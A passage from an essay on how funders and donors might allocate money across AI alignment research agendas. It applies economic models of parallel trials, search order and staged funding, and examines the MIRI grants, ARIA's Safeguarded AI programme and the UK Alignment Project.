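| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the Air Force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best.

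In the last plan, which Nelson left out and Scherer added, the Air Force builds one prototype and moves on to another only if the first is poor. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, and on these numbers it is best only if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

Scherer modelled trials that can fail completely and found that it is worth running more of them in parallel when success is more valuable and when each trial is less likely to succeed. Suppose a trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year for over two decades. If all the trials had to take place in the first year, the best number would be 108, with a 34% chance that every trial would fail.

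The Manhattan Project is the best-known real case. The US government began with five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. In December 1941 experts considered the centrifuge one of the best options, but within a year the government had cancelled the centrifuge production plant. The expected ranking of the methods changed several times, so if the government had backed only the favourite, it could easily have chosen badly.

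Alignment research meets Nelson's three conditions fairly well. The advance needed is large, experts disagree about the best approach, and a few years of theory cost far less than training frontier models. Speed also matters, because a deadline leaves little time to try approaches one after another. The model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research as a single stock of knowledge, so it cannot show which agendas to combine. It does give a reason to start early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger.

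The comparison with fighter design is weaker in two respects. An alignment agenda may never produce anything useful, whereas even a poor fighter design eventually flies. The Air Force can also learn from test flights which design is good, but a safety method that works on today's models may still fail on much more capable ones, and running ten approaches in parallel is less useful if nobody can tell which one has worked.

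### Which option to try first

If a funder can't fund every project at once, the project least likely to succeed may be the best one to fund first. Weitzman showed this in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), using the example of a company that could develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only the better one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
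| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Payoff | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if it is the only option | 55.5 | 19.7 |

With an interest rate of 10% per period, a company that can try both alpha and omega should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has a higher average payoff. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company saves the cost of researching alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available.

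Weitzman proved that the best order for trying projects can be found from a single number for each one, its reservation price. This is the sure payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to try the project. It is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The searcher should next try the remaining project with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best result so far is higher than every remaining reservation price.

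For a project that either succeeds or fails, with no discounting for time, the reservation price is the expected net gain divided by the chance of success. If two projects have the same expected net gain, the searcher should therefore try the one less likely to succeed first. But if every success would bring the same reward, the searcher should start with the project with the highest chance of success per dollar.

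The proof assumes that projects are independent, that the searcher tries them one at a time and finishes each one, and that there is no fixed deadline. None of these assumptions holds for alignment. If there is time for only one attempt, alpha is the better choice, so short timelines weaken the case for starting with a long shot. Correlation between projects can strengthen that case, because a project's result also shows whether similar projects are worth trying. For instance, a clear failure by ARC to explain small networks would help funders judge other plans that need complete explanations. The safest lesson for a funder is that a low chance of success isn't by itself a reason to try a project last.

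### Why researchers choose similar projects

Researchers left to themselves may not vary their approaches enough. Dasgupta and Maskin modelled two rival teams in a field where society benefits only from the best result and the winner takes the whole reward. A team that moves to a more unusual approach raises the chance that someone succeeds if the other team fails. Much of that benefit goes to society, so the team gives it too little weight, and both teams choose approaches that are too similar. The main proof assumes that the teams are alike and indifferent to risk, that the results of similar approaches are more correlated, and that unusual approaches cost more. The same result holds in a version where projects either succeed or fail, even if the winner doesn't take everything and the teams aren't indifferent to risk.

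The effect can be large with more teams. In the earlier example of ten projects that share an assumption, if one team switches to an unrelated approach, the chance that somebody succeeds rises as long as the new approach has more than a 0.6% chance of working. But if all the teams that succeed split the credit equally, the team itself gains only if that chance is above about 4.2%. Every team will neglect an approach whose chance of working falls between the two figures, although the field would be better off if one of them tried it.

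This is a plausible explanation for the neglect of ambitious theory that Christiano complains about. AI safety researchers don't compete for patents, but they do compete for recognition and jobs, which are easier to get in a popular area. The model also leaves out some benefits of working on similar things. Teams can learn from one another, and Dasgupta and Maskin explicitly set aside the value of independent confirmation. In alignment, a convincing but wrong solution could be disastrous, so it may be worth paying a second team to check the answer.

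### What a small donor should do

A person with $1,000 to give doesn't need to copy a foundation's portfolio. *The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof. Suppose a donor divides a small sum among several charities, giving x₁ to the first, x₂ to the second and so on. If the sum is too small to change what an extra dollar achieves at any of them, the total benefit is approximately:

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

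Each b is the benefit of giving another dollar to the corresponding charity. The total benefit is highest when all the money goes to the charity with the largest b. This holds even if the donor is unsure which charity that is, because they can use a best guess for each b.

For a $1,000 gift to ARC, the approximation is very good, since the gift is about one part in 4,500 of ARC's 2024 spending, excluding the METR grant. A $2 million gift would change how much the next dollar could do there, so the donor should consider splitting the money. *Philanthropic diversification* makes the same exception for very large gifts and very small charities. A donor might also split a gift if two projects each needed a small, known sum to go ahead.

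Funding can still be spread across the field when each donor supports only one group, as long as donors don't all choose the same one. If 1,000 donors each gave $10,000 to the group at the top of a published ranking, it would receive $10 million, and another group might have become the better choice long before the last gift arrived. Small donors therefore need up-to-date information about what others have already funded.

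### How donors can coordinate

Donors who know each other's plans may be tempted to wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will fill it, she can give her money to another charity instead, and vice versa. Both therefore have a reason to keep quiet and see what the other does. *Philanthropic coordination* describes a possible result, in which each donor funds their second choice because they expect the other to fund the favourite, which then gets nothing.

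GiveWell thought Alice and Bob should be honest and each pay half. Michelle Hutchinson suggested in a comment that they could instead pool what they know, fund the favourite once, and spend the rest on the next-best charity they can agree on. Her approach seems better for donors who share the aim of reducing takeover risk, since the risk doesn't depend on which of them pays for what.

A large funder can also discourage small ones. In 2014 the foundation Good Ventures expected to give more than all individual donors combined to the charities GiveWell recommended. It announced its grants first. If it had instead waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to a target, an individual's choice of charity would have had almost no effect. According to notes of a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a large funder that fills whatever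 gaps remain could lead individuals to give to less effective charities.

AI safety already has one formal system for coordinating grants, the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used it to advise the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Several recommenders state how valuable each additional amount of money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm then takes turns allocating money on each recommender's behalf. Suppose one recommender values a theory group's first $500,000 highly and its next $500,000 much less. If another recommender's turns have already supplied the first $500,000, the algorithm can spend the original recommender's share elsewhere. The main track of the fund's 2026 round has six recommenders and $10–20 million.

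This deals well with diminishing returns within an organisation, but a separate set of values for each applicant doesn't by itself account for correlation between applicants. If five monitoring groups all depend on the same assumption, each may look worth funding alone, and the recommenders have to remember to value the fifth group less once the other four have money. One remedy would be to ask them to name the main assumption behind each project and to limit how much money depends on any one assumption.

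## Paying for gambles in stages

A funder can pay for a gamble in stages. If the project is visibly failing at an early stage, the funder can stop it and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

Suppose an agenda costs $10 million a year for three years and has a 10% chance of success, and that half of all failures become visible after the first year. Of 100 such agendas, 90 will fail, and the funder can stop 45 of them after a year. The chance of stopping is therefore 45%, and the expected cost is:

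$10 million + 55% × $20 million = $21 million

Committing to all three years at the start would cost $30 million for the same 10% chance of success. A funder with $210 million could back seven agendas that way, or about ten by paying in stages. When the funder has to pay the remaining $20 million, the agenda's chance of success has also risen to 18%, as in the earlier example of a year without failure.

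### Late, weak and mistaken tests

The table changes the test and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column divides the expected cost by the chance of success.

| What the test reveals | Expected cost | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30.0 million | 10% | $300 million |
| Half of failures, after one year | $21.0 million | 10% | $210 million |
| Half of failures, after two years | $25.5 million | 10% | $255 million |
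| A tenth of failures, after one year | $28.2 million | 10% | $282 million |
| Half of failures after one year, but it also stops a fifth of the successes | $20.6 million | 8% | $258 million |

Staging saves the funder little when an agenda has no clear tests. A group looking for better concepts for thinking about AI minds, for example, might work for a year without producing anything that shows whether it is on the right track. If only a tenth of failures are visible after a year, the funder saves just $1.8 million. Such work may still be worth funding, but the funder should expect to pay nearly the full price.

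In the last row, the test sometimes stops a promising agenda by mistake. The cost per success is still below $300 million, so a funder who can put the savings into equally good projects should use the test. If the test stopped more than about 32% of the eventual successes, paying for all three years would be better.

A funder with nowhere equally good to put the money should be more careful about using the test. On the earlier illustrative inputs, ARC's main goal is worth about 32 basis points of reduced takeover risk, so losing a fifth of its successes would forgo about 6 basis points. At $5.4 million per basis point, the price Sempere thought a funder should be eager to pay, that loss is worth about $34 million, far more than the $9.4 million the test saves. But if ARC's estimated effect should be reduced from 2% to 0.45%, the loss is worth less than $8 million, and the test is worth using.

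### Choosing milestones

A milestone is useful if projects that will succeed usually reach it and projects that will fail usually don't. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success, and 90% of eventual successes would reach the milestone. If half of the eventual failures would reach it too, passing raises the project's chance of success to about 17%. If 80% of the failures would, passing raises it only to 11%, and the funder learns almost nothing.

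Explaining the small AlgZoo networks looks like a good milestone for ARC. Outsiders could check the result, and ARC's plan can't work without something like it. Even Matolcsi has said a similar result would impress him. The conjecture that OpenAI's model refuted in December 2026 would have been a poor milestone, because ARC's plan never required it.

Researchers usually know which tests they can pass, and their jobs may depend on passing. Even honest changes can weaken a test. If a funder had treated ARC's contest as a milestone, they would have learned less from the second phase, because the organisers had changed the networks to suit methods like ARC's. It is safer for the funder and the researchers to agree on the test, the date and an outside judge before the funder pays anything.

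A team that misses its goal can also announce a new one. Sometimes the new goal is better, so a funder shouldn't refuse every change. But the funder should treat each change as a new application, and ask whether it would fund the project if a stranger had proposed it.

Researchers will also find it easier to report failure if their salaries don't stop the next day. In the original example, paying every stopped project $5 million to wind down would raise the expected cost from $21 million to $23.25 million, still well below $30 million.

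### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, argued that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. He called his approach "hits-based giving", because a few enormous successes might account for most of a foundation's impact and make up for many failures. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He thought this approach suited philanthropists because they don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide public, so they can support ideas too early or unusual for governments and investors.

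He said a foundation looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. It should let a few well-informed people make decisions, even if they can't fully justify them in writing, and give strong leaders money with few conditions. In return, its staff should study a field deeply, consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, and be open about their doubts.

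This fits his 2011 warning about rough estimates better than it may seem to. He wanted foundations to rely on people who knew a subject very well, which can work only if a foundation is good at choosing those people.

His main evidence was a few famous grants. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which may have saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. These cases show that a single grant can have enormous effects, but they don't show how often risky grants succeed, because nobody counted the failures. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out.

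Giving money with few conditions also conflicts with stopping projects that miss a milestone. If researchers expect to lose their funding after one bad year, they may choose safer problems, which would lower the chance of a breakthrough.

### Evidence from the life sciences

Mario Capecchi faced this choice in 1980, when he applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. The project worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

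*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more patient funding produces more work of this kind. It studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large non-profit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people rather than projects, usually for five years at first, and asks for only their five best papers at renewal. A typical NIH grant funds a specified project for about three years, and failure makes renewal unlikely.

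The comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on grants from the NIH and others. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Howard Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

The appointment raised the number of papers an investigator published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for year of publication. We would expect this pattern if they took more risks, and it is hard to explain by talent alone.

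The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so the institute may simply have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. The institute's investigators also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The authors still think incentives explain most of the difference in breakthroughs. That is plausible, but the study can't cleanly separate the effect of patient funding from the effect of generous budgets.

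The results fit a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three authors. In his model, a funder who wants new ideas should tolerate early failure and reward later success. The funder may even do best to promise not to stop a project after a poor start, although stopping would save money at that point. In the three-year example, such a promise would cost $30 million instead of $21 million. It would lower the cost per success only if it raised the chance of success from 10% to more than about 14.3%.

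The Howard Hughes institute gave scientists time before judging them on their results. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and Azoulay and colleagues found that recent achievements affected only the second decision. Scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

A funder of alignment research could copy this by evaluating the research agenda early and the team later. For example, if ARC found that mechanistic explanations of large networks were infeasible, the funder could stop paying for that plan but give the same researchers a year to find another. The full Howard Hughes timetable would probably be too slow, because the two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, and on Christiano's timelines broadly superhuman AI could easily arrive before then.

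### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it, worth $14.6 million in total.

| Year | Grant | Period | Main reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | One year | The research might be better than it looked, and MIRI had helped in other ways |
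| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | One very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Similar to the earlier grants |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | Similar, with a committee setting the amount |

Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy closely reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. Most concerned how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to check. The reviewers included eight academics and four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plan.

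Most of the advisers were unimpressed and thought the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

Open Philanthropy still paid MIRI $500,000, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work. MIRI had also described the alignment problem early and in detail, and might produce other benefits that nobody could predict. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the work better than the others did, but his optimism is also a small reason to wonder whether he leans towards optimism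 about ambitious theory in general.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the review was a poor test of its progress.

Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. Renewal would then probably require a clearer case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other benefit. Open Philanthropy instead renewed the grant after one year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that this was largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. The researcher's review was evidence, but more about the quality of one result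 than about the relevance of MIRI's plan.

By then MIRI had started a line of research that aimed to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent. It kept most of this work private, so outsiders could hardly judge it. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the $7.7 million grant, its largest ever. Eight months later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Open Philanthropy was due to pay another $4.4 million for 2021.

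Soares didn't know whether his team had carried out the plan badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. These explanations have very different implications for other theorists, so the failure taught the field less than a clear negative result would have. But MIRI stopped voluntarily, partly because it thought the work was too slow for the deadline. Its general funding left it free to try something else.

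In January 2024, MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that the organisation would probably prioritise policy and communications over research (MIRI, 2024). By December, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments worked together to suspend frontier AI research. Its new focus was informing policymakers and the public, though it still supported some alignment research. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year, so the organisation was still operating after the research plan that attracted much of its funding had ended.

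### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) stopped part of its largest alignment gamble, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, before paying for that part. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could do useful work in areas like electricity supply with mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

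The agency planned to spend £18 million on a new non-profit that would develop the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered to pay up to five teams, of one or two full-time people each, to spend three and a half months writing detailed proposals. The agency would then choose one team to receive the £18 million.

ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably reject every team, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. One of them asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", which he hadn't realised was an option.

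The proposal stage would have taken at most about three person-years of work, which costs very little compared with £18 million. ARIA had learned that other developers would probably do much of the work anyway, so its own contribution would be smaller, even though the teams hadn't failed a test. Staging can therefore save money even when a project is going well, if the funder keeps checking what would happen without the project.

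ARIA later cancelled a second phase of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, though it let existing projects finish. It said faster AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over. Dalrymple had also cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

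The agency moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write software with mathematical proofs of correctness. Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It no longer relies on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has been open about the change of goal and still publishes the original plan for comparison. But a funder concerned only with takeover should assess the revised plan as a new project, because secure software would help in some takeover scenarios and do little in others.

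By December 2026 ARIA was accepting cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis but had not yet announced the first awards. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and another group will try to break what they build. This provides much clearer early tests than the original plan did.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has spread its money across many small gambles. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Governments, companies and charities later raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects for an average of about £450,000 each.

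Grants of this size make a good first stage. If six of the 60 projects turned out to be very promising, AISI could give each of them another £5 million, for a total of £30 million. Without follow-on funding, a successful early result might not be developed further, because a typical grant is far too small to pay for an agenda like ARC's over several years.

The British government announced the grants and a second round in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It therefore committed to the second round before any of the first projects could have produced results, though early results could still influence which projects get money in that round. By December 2026 the first grants were less than ten months old, which is too soon to judge most theoretical work fairly.

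### The lack of public evaluations

Little has been published to help donors judge how such gambles are going. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes estimates of how much a donation to a particular AI safety organisation reduces extinction risk. Michael Dickens replied that the field had no equivalent of GiveWell. Sempere had built some models in 2021, but anyone estimating this would have to invent many of the inputs, and readers would disagree about them.

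Other replies suggested that incentives matter too. A staff member at Manifund, a charitable funding platform, pointed out that large grant-makers will get money whether or not they publish their analyses, and that publishing exposes them to criticism. AI safety is also a small field, so evaluators may have to criticise people they know. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date.

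Some evaluation does happen in private. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. As of April 2026, Manifund had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others planned.

Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of its first MIRI grant, but its explanation of the later $7.7 million grant was much shorter. Smaller donors often treat a large funder's renewal as a sign that a project is doing well. This is risky because a funder can renew and increase its support while most of its advisers' doubts remain, as happened with MIRI.

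Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested in reply to Trazzi that evaluators state a set of assumptions and estimate what another million dollars would achieve if those assumptions were true. An evaluator could publish one estimate for donors who expect AI systems to solve alignment without ARC and another for donors who don't, then update both when ARC reaches or misses a milestone.
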